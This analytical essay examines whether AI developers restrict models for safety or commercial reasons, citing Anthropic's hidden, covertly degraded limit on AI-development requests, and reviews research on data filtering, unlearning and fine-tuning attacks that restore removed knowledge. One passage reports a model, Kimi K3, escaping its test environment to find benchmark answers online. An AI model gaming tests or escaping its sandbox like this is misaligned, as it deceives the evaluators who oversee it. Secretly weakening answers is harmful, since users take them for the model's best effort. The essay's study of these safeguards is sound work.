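Some developers' policies suggest that they restrict models for fear of being sued, though they rarely say so. Cohere's safety framework covers malware and child sexual exploitation, as well as insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. METR notes that Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA emphasize risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophes. A biased hiring tool is not a catastrophe as most of the other policies use the term, but the company that deploys it could be sued. Legal exposure is a plausible reason for Cohere's list, although a company concerned only about the victims might write the same one.

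Reputation can push a company toward more restriction or less. A developer would face public anger if its model helped with a serious attack, but blocking too much annoys customers every day. Nolan notes that some users had accused Anthropic of blocking harmless requests even before Fable 5. She also reports that just over a week before the launch, the company had confidentially filed to go public, which gave it more reason to avoid both problems.

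### Making a withheld model releasable

A restriction can also let a company sell a model it would otherwise have to withhold. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic charged twice the standard price of Opus 4.8 for the model. According to the company's early data, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without falling back to another model.

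Commercial and safety motives partly align here. A developer that has promised not to release a dangerous model without safeguards can earn more by building good ones, but it also gains by deciding that its safeguards are good enough. In this case, Anthropic made that judgment itself. It set a high but limited standard for Fable 5's cyber classifiers. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them quickly if someone published a jailbreak that worked on most tasks.

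### Keeping rivals from copying the model

Fable 5 also has a classifier for attempts at distillation, in which another developer trains a model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives a safety reason for preventing this, which is that distillation could help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's without comparable safeguards. Distillation also lets a rival get some of the results of very expensive training for the price of sending queries, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to prevent it.

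In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published on Interconnects, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert suggests why distillation is hard to stop. He suspects that a model's written-out reasoning is especially useful for training other models, and that a company could not fully prevent its model from revealing this reasoning without making it much less intelligent. If he is right, a company has to decide how much quality to give up to protect its investment. Any developer with something worth copying faces that choice, whatever it thinks about safety, so a limit on distillation is weak evidence of a company's motives.

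### The hidden limit on AI development

The most disputed case is the hidden limit on AI development work that Fable 5 had when Anthropic launched it on June 9, 2026. Anthropic disclosed the limit in a short passage of the 319-page system card. It applied to requests aimed at developing frontier (the most advanced) language models. Anthropic's examples were building software that feeds data into pretraining or systems that spread training over many computers, and designing specialized AI chips.

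Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage. The methods for weakening answers included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity as it ran, and slightly adjusting its weights. Anthropic expected the 0.03% of traffic affected to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Those figures are averages over all customers. A few organizations could have encountered the limit every day, although most customers would never have encountered it. If the affected organizations sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all of the weakened answers, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests. If they sent 1% of the traffic, it would have affected about 3%.

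Anthropic's main stated reason was that Fable 5 might help other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. The company said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. In its February report, the company had written that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models and governments less time to regulate them, but the company wrote that it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. A limit that also slows other American developers could weaken that lead.

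Anthropic gave two more reasons. It wanted to enforce its existing ban on using Claude to develop competing models, and to reduce the risk that an undetected flaw in its own model might lead the model to undermine research at another AI company. Anthropic considered this unlikely, but a limit that gives rivals less reason to use Fable 5 for important research leaves fewer opportunities for it to happen.

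Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the measure "secret sabotage". In a post quoted by Goldman, he wrote that it lent far more weight to the view that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Ball was claiming that the measure damaged the credibility of AI safety, which is narrower than claiming that Anthropic's concern was fake. Lambert went further and called it a market entrenchment tactic. He asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to send these requests to a weaker model, as it did for biology and hacking. Other researchers objected that the limit would hold back science and concentrate power.

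Anthropic reversed its decision almost immediately. On June 10 a spokesperson told Goldman that the company would make the limit visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". The next day Anthropic revised the system card to say that flagged requests in its apps would go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, and that API developers would receive a reason for the refusal. The company warned that the change might cause more false positives.

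The company apologized for the secrecy but not for the restriction itself. Fable 5 still would not help with these requests at full strength, and Willison thought dropping the whole category would have been far better. A heading in the revised card still called the initial version "competitive use safeguards". This is thin evidence of motive, but it suggests that at least some people at the company saw the limit as a way to restrict competitors.

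### What secrecy gained and what it cost

Anthropic argued for secrecy on the practical ground that users can probe a visible limit. To stop people from getting around a visible classifier by rewording their requests, the developer has to make it cover similar requests too, many of them harmless. A hidden limit may therefore be less disruptive, judged only by how many honest requests it affects.

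The secrecy was partial, however. Anthropic had disclosed that the limit existed, so a rival laboratory knew to look for it. It could run the code that Fable 5 wrote, measure how well it performed and compare it with the work of other models or its own engineers. A student or a small company would find this much harder. The well-funded developers that Anthropic most wanted to slow down could therefore detect the limit most easily.

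The main harm to users is that they can mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best attempt. Suppose an engineer asks for help with the software that coordinates a large training run. If the request is visibly routed to Opus 4.8, the engineer knows to check the answer more carefully or use another tool. If Fable 5 gives a worse answer without notice, the engineer may spend days looking for a fault in the equipment, or pay for a training run that could not have worked. A researcher might publish the poor result as evidence about a method. The developer also has limited control over how much the answer degrades. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes of the limit had caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

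The limit also undermines trust among users whose requests it never affects. All models make mistakes, and once users know that some are deliberate, anyone working on AI has to wonder whether each odd answer is one of them. Lambert wrote that he could not trust Fable 5 in his own field. Knowing that the limit affects 0.03% of traffic would not help him much, because he cannot tell whether his requests are affected.

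For ordinary commercial models, the drawbacks of hiding a limit in this way seem to outweigh the benefits. Anthropic's own practice supports that judgment, since it used visible fallbacks for biology and hacking, where attackers also have strong reasons to probe the safeguards and the company had much better evidence of danger. If visible limits were acceptable there, it is hard to see why the limit on AI development had to be hidden.

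### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

When a limit would serve both safety and commercial interests, the company's stated reason is weak evidence of its motive. Better evidence comes from whether the limit matches the measured danger, whether it also applies to the developer, whether the company discloses it, and whether vetted outsiders can get an exemption. A commercial limit might pass any one of these tests, so they are most informative together.

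Anthropic's cyber limits track measured danger fairly well. The company tightened them when its models became much better at writing exploits, and it has since both loosened and tightened them. With Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but kept a wider safety margin around riskier work because the new model was more capable.

The evidence for the AI development limit is weaker. Mythos 5 was clearly useful for AI development. In one test, it made the training of a small language model run about 70 times faster, where a fourfold speedup represents four to eight hours of human effort. But Anthropic judged in June that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research and did not seem close to replacing the company's senior researchers. A model can help a rival without crossing that threshold, so the limit could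 still be justified. However, Anthropic had no measurement of how much Fable 5 would speed up other developers, or of how much harm that would do.

The danger may also be greater than Anthropic reported. In February, the company claimed that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. This makes caution more reasonable, but the case for caution applies at least as much to Anthropic's own use of its models as to anyone else's.

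The AI development limit fails the test of binding the developer. Anthropic used Mythos 5 extensively in its own research and engineering, and said that AI assistance was meaningfully speeding up its work. It can defend the exemption on the grounds that it has safeguards other developers may lack. But this lets Anthropic judge which developers are safe enough to go faster, and it chose itself. Four months earlier, it had dropped its promise to halt its own development, arguing that careless developers would otherwise set the pace. That argument also fits the limit on rivals quite well, but both decisions helped Anthropic stay ahead.

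A limit that does not bind its developer does not prove a commercial motive, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. The gap was serious, but it gave Anthropic no obvious advantage over rivals, and the purpose of the limit is hard to doubt. Developers also need some unrestricted access to test what their models can do. An exemption is stronger evidence of a commercial motive when it covers the activity in which the developer competes with the people it restricts, as it did in June.

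Whether a company discloses a limit matters a great deal to users, but it is weaker evidence of the company's motive. A purely commercial limit can be completely open, as contract terms against building competing products usually are, and a company worried about misuse may have an honest reason to hide a limit. At launch, Anthropic did not show users when its AI development limit affected an individual request. It later made the fallback visible, but its reasons for having the limit stayed the same. The company's earlier record is better evidence of sincerity. In February it had published its concern about speeding up other developers, so it did not invent the concern to excuse the June restriction.

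Anthropic has a program that exempts vetted life scientists from its biology safeguards, and in September it planned a similar one for its cyber safeguards. Its description of these programs does not include AI development. If the classifiers leave the vast majority of AI research alone, as intended, few people would need an exemption for it, and vetting them should be manageable. Opening a program to university and nonprofit groups that study how large models train would cost the company few sales. It would also show whether the limit is meant for careless developers or for everyone outside the company.

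## Removing an ability before training or after it

A company that restricts a subject has to decide whether to act before or after the model learns it. Supporters of early limits say it is easier to keep knowledge out of a network than to take it out. Experiments since 2025 largely support this for precise, factual knowledge, although outsiders could often put it back into small models for less than $100. For behavior, such as refusing harmful requests, the very start of training was often not the best time to begin.

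### Why later training leaves knowledge behind

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Each prediction error slightly changes many of the weights, so what the model learns about viruses is mixed with what it learns about grammar and chemistry. The virology isn't in a separate part of the network that a developer could simply delete.

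Refusal training changes only how a model responds and is not meant to remove the underlying ability. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that this training often affects only the first few tokens of a response. A model that has learned to open with an apology may still comply once an attacker gets it past those first words.

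OpenAI's researchers removed refusals from their open-weight model, gpt-oss, before its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they gave the model an extra round of training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its abilities on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

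Unlearning interferes with how the model processes a subject. In one common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the developer trains the model so that its internal activity on passages about the unwanted subject moves toward a random pattern, while its activity on other passages stays steady. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the activity that harmful text produces in a direction unrelated to the original one. Either way, the model answers questions on the subject badly.

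The speed of relearning suggests that much of the knowledge survives unlearning. A model that had lost a subject should relearn it about as slowly as one that never encountered it. Rathi and Radford found that, before fine-tuning, a model treated with RMU was far worse at medical text than models trained on filtered data. But when they fine-tuned it on medical articles, its error fell steeply almost at once, while the models trained on filtered data improved gradually.

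Stronger evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, where circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned a model on general Wikipedia articles. Those articles could hardly have taught the model the missing biology, so it must have had that knowledge all along. The result also means that a company adapting a downloaded model for harmless purposes could remove the protection by accident.

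### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch that were identical except for their data. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which had a higher proportion of instructional and specialist material. The researchers wanted models with little knowledge of topics such as how a virus becomes more transmissible. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of facts related to bioweapons work but fairly harmless in themselves.

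The filter in *Deep Ignorance* had two stages. For the keyword stage, another language model extracted telling terms from 24,453 scientific papers to produce a blocklist of about 6,000 entries. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further review. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned to tell worrying passages from ordinary biology. Keyword searches take very little computation, and they cleared more than 91% of documents, so the classifier had relatively little to read. It used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model did. According to a summary by EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, the pipeline processed more than 400 million documents.

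The researchers' strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword stage caught, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents. This rule is crude because a textbook chapter on immunity can easily contain two terms from the list. A weaker version used the classifier for the final 50 billion tokens and removed about half as many documents from that portion as the strong filter did. Neither version noticeably lowered the models' scores on general knowledge or common sense.

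The researchers also had to fix the WMDP-Bio test, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more than filtering did.

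The early method first showed a clear advantage when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers over about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Earlier post-training safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as the post-training methods in the comparison. Their scores rose, but O'Brien wrote in a 2025 summary that they were still well below the unfiltered model's at the end. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

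The researchers also had Claude rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the last phase of training. They expected this to make the removed ability even harder to restore than filtering alone did, but the attempt failed. The false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they taught the models the test's vocabulary.

Filtering and circuit breaking worked best together because they fail in different ways. A filtered model could still answer questions about a passage in its context, while circuit breaking largely prevented this. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

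### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents must either discard a long article on farming because of one paragraph on food poisoning or keep that paragraph. Rathi and Radford instead filtered single tokens. They trained a classifier to mark tokens that belong to an unwanted subject, taking the surrounding words into account because "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software. One version of the method left the marked tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, while the other replaced them with a placeholder.

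The researchers tried to keep models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, while preserving biology, the most closely related subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Among models that performed equally poorly on medicine, token filtering damaged biology performance less than document filtering.

Their best-known result is that token filtering caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in the largest model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. To calculate this, they first plotted how the error of unfiltered models on medical text falls as training computation increases. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computation C ends up with a certain error, and an unfiltered model would reach the same error with a smaller amount, C′. The slowdown is then:

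slowdown = C / C′

A 7,000-fold slowdown means that the filtered model predicts medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. On that basis, document filtering made the 1.8-billion-parameter model predict medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million parameters, and token filtering made it equivalent to one with about 21 million. The main series included no model that small, so the 21 million figure probably relies on extrapolating the trend line.

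The slowdown also grew with model size, because unfiltered models got better at medicine as they grew, while filtered ones improved much more slowly. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use filtering on large commercial models.

However, the slowdown measures how ignorant the model is, and is a poor guide to how hard it would be to teach. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical articles, the model trained with token filtering needed 13 times as much text to catch up with an unfiltered model as the one treated with RMU did. For document filtering, the ratio was only 1.5. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered by document but found a much larger advantage over unlearning, so the size of the benefit depends on the model, the subject and the test.

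The filtered models lost practical medical knowledge. They scored near chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, and one generated the sentence "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria." Token filtering slightly reduced their biology scores but had no visible effect on other subjects.

When the researchers deliberately mislabeled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline material and training a larger model on the rest, but the model then gets somewhat worse at everything.

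### The price of putting knowledge back

Resistance rose by an order of magnitude, but from a very low starting point. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one run of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing time. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run several thousand at little extra cost.

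Its researchers think that good training data may be the real obstacle. They point out that WMDP, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But an attacker doesn't need test questions, and much of the text in the experiment came from published papers. The figure therefore probably overstates the cost for knowledge already in the scientific literature. It may be more accurate for knowledge that specialists have never written down in one place.

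Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as chatbots learn from sentences. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The filter therefore affected mainly viral proteins, and its effect grew with model size. But the missing sequences are in public databases, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance even in the largest model, for $47 to $79.

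One response is to train the model to be bad at a subject during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data, then interrupted normal training at regular intervals for a step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of those documents. Compared with filtering alone, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to bring a model of about 1 billion parameters to the unfiltered model's error. Combining the same filter with unlearning after pretraining raised the amount needed by only about 50%.

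In absolute terms, though, the attacker needed about 2.1 million tokens, or 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. About 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, were enough to overcome filtering alone. *Deep Ignorance* found filtering much more resistant, perhaps partly because it tested knowledge of facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which may improve as the model picks up how such articles are written, before it learns much medicine.

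Developers that keep control of their weights benefit from being able to add knowledge easily. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could pretrain one filtered model for the public and then teach a copy the missing material for vetted users, without starting again. Nobody has found a good way to do the reverse and reliably remove knowledge from a fully trained model. This asymmetry is a good reason to filter early when a model is hosted, because outsiders can't fine-tune its weights at will. But attackers can teach an open-weight model the missing material as easily as its developer can.

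### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Anthropic and OpenAI reported very different experiences with filtering pretraining data in 2025. In Anthropic's study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported a 33% relative reduction in harmful capability with no significant loss in other capabilities.

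Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the weapons-related questions correctly, and their filtered model answered 30.8%. Guessing would have given 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the model beat chance, or about 33%. The effect seems real, since it is well outside the margin of error, but the model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with and kept most of it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what filtering removed.

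To choose a filter, Chen and colleagues created artificial harmful and harmless documents and compared how well classifiers told them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, performed best. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. But the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the artificial documents differed too much from real ones. A developer that judged filters only by their accuracy on such documents would have chosen the wrong one, and might not have found out until after an expensive pretraining run.

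OpenAI got a less favorable result with gpt-oss, for which it had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before pretraining. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had not had the same cut, after training both to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse in biology if the cut had worked, but it didn't. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins", though they added that an attacker might not gain much by restoring the missing biology.

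O'Brien found it hard to reconcile OpenAI's result with the positive ones. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI tested much weaker filtering. Halving a dataset still leaves a model thousands of documents to learn from, whereas the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* was meant to catch every one. Rathi and Radford's experiment with deliberate errors supports this explanation, since a little leakage was enough to undo much of the effect. OpenAI also compared two different models, which may have differed in other ways that affected biology. Its result is good evidence against removing only part of the material on a subject, but weak evidence against removing all of it.

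### Whether a model must know about harm to refuse it

Some researchers object that filtering can make a model less safe, because a model that has never read anything abusive can't recognize abuse when a user asks for it. Two studies from 2025, one led by Kenneth Li and the other by Pratyush Maini, support this objection. *Deep Ignorance* reports that both found that models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to trick after safety training than models that had seen such text. Maini and colleagues concluded that safety is not a matter of censorship, and preferred to rewrite harmful passages to explain what was wrong with them.

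*Deep Ignorance* proposes that filtering training data affects knowledge and propensity differently. Designing a pathogen requires precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the ability. Insulting someone or going along with a harmful request requires no special facts, so filtering only removes examples that would have helped the model recognize the behavior. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the results for both knowledge and propensity.

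Rathi and Radford tested the objection for knowledge. They trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Lacking the knowledge apparently made refusal easier to learn. But the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

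The researchers suspect that the successful model was separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is much easier than judging whether a request is harmful. Document filtering leaves stray medical words in the remaining text, which may make this separation harder. Their explanation is plausible because filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease, a finer distinction within medicine.

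This limits how useful the result is for safeguards against weapons. A developer that filters out virology wants a model that declines to help enhance a virus but still answers a student's questions about vaccination. The two requests share most of their vocabulary, so a model that refuses whatever sounds unfamiliar may refuse both. Li and Maini's objection therefore seems right about abusive behavior and wrong about refusing a whole technical field. It may also be right about separating dangerous requests from harmless ones within a field, which is where developers most need help.

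### When safety data should start

Besides filtering text out of the pretraining data, a developer can add text that teaches the model how to behave. Sam and colleagues tested when in pretraining to begin adding it, using models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The added text included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, as well as requests paired with refusals. For one set of models, they also inserted a special warning tag at random points in harmful passages.

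They introduced this material at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe text, so the model that never received the material was in effect trained on filtered data.

The best time depended on how the researchers then generated text with the model. In ordinary generation, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. The alternative, SafeBeam, writes ten possible continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the warning tag.

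| How the researchers used the model | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Ordinary generation, after pretraining or instruction training | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary generation, after harmless fine-tuning on math problems | About 20% |
| SafeBeam, in all three of these conditions | The start |
| SafeBeam, against computer-optimized jailbreaks | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to recognize which text should be tagged, and a model trained with the tags from the start has longer to develop that ability. Consistent with this, the model's internal activity separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the tags were present from the start. For ordinary generation, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts first. If refusal training starts too soon, the model may learn shallow cues for refusing, such as alarming words, and these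 may not last. They present both explanations as guesses.

The model that never received the safety data was the least safe of the four in ordinary generation right after pretraining, which is consistent with Li and Maini's findings. Introducing the data early did not make the models less capable. Their average score on general tests was 37.2% when the data was introduced at the start of pretraining and 35.6% when it was introduced 60% of the way through.

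One weakness of the experiment is that models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more data did not consistently produce safer models, so the amount can't explain everything. Glarou and Jaggi controlled for this in their own method by giving late starters the same number of suppression steps, packed closer together. Starting 60% of the way through pretraining still produced the most resistance to fine-tuning. In a model of 521 million parameters, an attacker needed 16 times as much text as after filtering alone, while starting at the beginning raised the amount 13.5 times. But the late start hurt performance in biology more, and its advantage in resistance shrank as models grew. Both studies suggest that a model has to know something before a developer can usefully train it to avoid or suppress a subject.

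Other researchers have tried adding safety text in mid-training, near the end of the process, when it costs less to experiment. Their results appear to conflict. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that models given this text stayed safe when later training contained little safety data, while models without it became less safe. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data in later training could override what the model had learned. These findings are compatible if mid-training protects a model when later training lacks safety data, but not when later training contradicts the safety text, as it does when an attacker fine-tunes the model to comply with harmful requests.

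Training text about AI itself can also affect a model's behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the training text about AI systems. Adding invented examples of AI behaving well in high-stakes situations made the models better behaved, even without filtering out stories of AI behaving badly. This again fits the idea that adding good examples improves behavior more than removing bad ones.

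### Small models and harmless subjects

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones companies sell, because each comparison requires at least two complete pretraining runs. The trend up to a few billion parameters favors filtering, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that a filter misses. They would like the trend tested beyond 7 billion parameters.

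Researchers who use small models also have to study stand-ins for dangerous skills. A model with 1 billion parameters can't help anyone make a weapon, filtered or not, so an experiment on weapons skills would show nothing. Medicine is a convenient stand-in because small models can learn some of it, but it is a very large subject with its own vocabulary. Glarou and Jaggi removed documents containing 20% of their training text to suppress medical knowledge. Knowledge specific to weapons takes up much less text, so removing it should mean discarding less data, but it is harder to separate from legitimate biology and chemistry.

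The tests are also narrow because they measure how well a model predicts text or picks the right answer. A model that lacks facts about viruses might still be good at finding the fault in a failed experiment, which depends more on general reasoning. None of these studies measured whether filtering reduces the help a person gets with practical work.

Labeling the data is another difficulty. Rathi and Radford used models far more capable than the ones they were training to decide which tokens were medical. A company building the world's most advanced model has no stronger model to label its data, so it would have to rely on an older one to identify material whose danger may become apparent only once the new model exists.

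## Whether an omitted ability stays out

An ability that a developer leaves out of a model can return in three ways. A user can supply the missing knowledge, someone can fine-tune the model on it, or the model can have enough general skill to do the task without it. *Deep Ignorance* tested the first two on small models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, has since published results for a commercial-size model that suggest general skill is a serious problem when the restricted subject is hacking.

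### How an ability can return

Someone using a chatbot used to have to work out what knowledge the model lacked, find it and paste it in. An agent, a model that works through long tasks with software tools, can run its own searches. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, escaped from a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Only a company that hosts its model can limit what the model searches or screen what users paste in.

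Fine-tuning requires the weights or a service that lets customers train a hosted model. It was cheap for the small models described above, but large models need much more hardware. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) lists the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Fine-tuning it is probably feasible for a well-funded company or a government but not for most individuals, and anyone who does it can share the result.

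A model with enough general skill can work out what the filter removed without modification or outside help, in which case the ability was never fully absent. Hosted models can recover an ability this way too, although their developers can still block its use with a classifier.

### What Moonshot removed

In October 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The company first offered it through its own apps and API, and promised to publish the weights by November 4. TechNode reported on November 5 that the weights were on Hugging Face.

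Much of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. As Moonshot did more of it, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

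Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*).

This filtering came late in training, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data from the beginning. K3.1 Pro was built on K3, so it presumably inherited whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining, and the filter limited only what it learned afterward. Moonshot's results are therefore weak evidence about what a developer could achieve by filtering hacking material out of pretraining.

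### Twice the failures, five sixths of the gain

Moonshot measured the effect with its own unpublished test. Maier explains that the tasks involve recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems, with protections against attack switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to make the program run whatever code the attacker chooses, which is known as arbitrary code execution.

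Constantin gives four scores on this test, including one for a rival open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks unsolved | Points above Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 66.7% | – |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% | 57.2 |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% | 52.4 |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the released model kept about five sixths of the unfiltered version's gain over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 percentage points).

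Both readings are correct, and which one matters more depends on what an attacker needs. Suppose the model's chance of producing each working exploit equals its test score, and the results are independent. If an attack requires five working exploits, the unfiltered version would complete it about 61% of the time and the released version about 35%, so the extra failures are a real obstacle. An attacker who needs only one exploit and has two programs to try would succeed about 99% of the time with the unfiltered version and about 96% with the released version, so filtering makes almost no difference. Either attacker would still be much better off with the released model than with K3, which would complete the five-exploit attack about 0.4% of the time and the easier one about 56% of the time.

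The test may also be very small. The four scores match 7, 19, 17 and 18 solved tasks out of 21, the smallest number of tasks that could produce all four. This is only an inference, because 42 or 63 tasks would also fit. But if there were 21, the measured effect of filtering was two tasks, and another run could easily have given a different result.

Even a larger test of this kind would be a poor guide to how well the model would find new flaws unaided or move through a company's network, because the model starts with a known flaw and a hint. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost points.

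Moonshot's scores don't show why so much of the gain survived. General programming practice may have made up for the missing security data, or the filter may have let some of that data through. Rathi and Radford had found that such leaks can matter a great deal. The comparison is still useful because developers rarely publish results for the same model with and without a restriction. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked to publish them.

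### A moving limit

On Moonshot's test, the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro scored higher than DeepSeek's open model, while the released version scored below it. If the scores are reliable, filtering kept K3.1 Pro from setting a new high among these open models.

According to Maier, Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. A developer that uses this comparison to decide what to release can keep releasing more capable hacking models, as long as closed models improve first.

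The rule also treats a closed model's full ability as already available to the public. For example, the public could use Fable 5 only with its hacking blocks in place. A somewhat less capable open-weight model can therefore give an ordinary attacker much more help than a stronger hosted one.

### Outside tests of K3 and K3.1 Pro

The best independent baseline comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the earlier Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the leading models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study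 shows*.

K3's 32% on ExploitBench is not comparable to the 33.3% that Moonshot reported. ExploitBench measures progress through several stages of an exploit, and K3 scored 32% without achieving arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. Moonshot's test requires arbitrary code execution, and K3 passed a third of its tasks, so those tasks were evidently easier for K3, perhaps because of the hints or the choice of software. An 81% score on them doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro could exploit 81% of the flaws in other software.

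The two institutes also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

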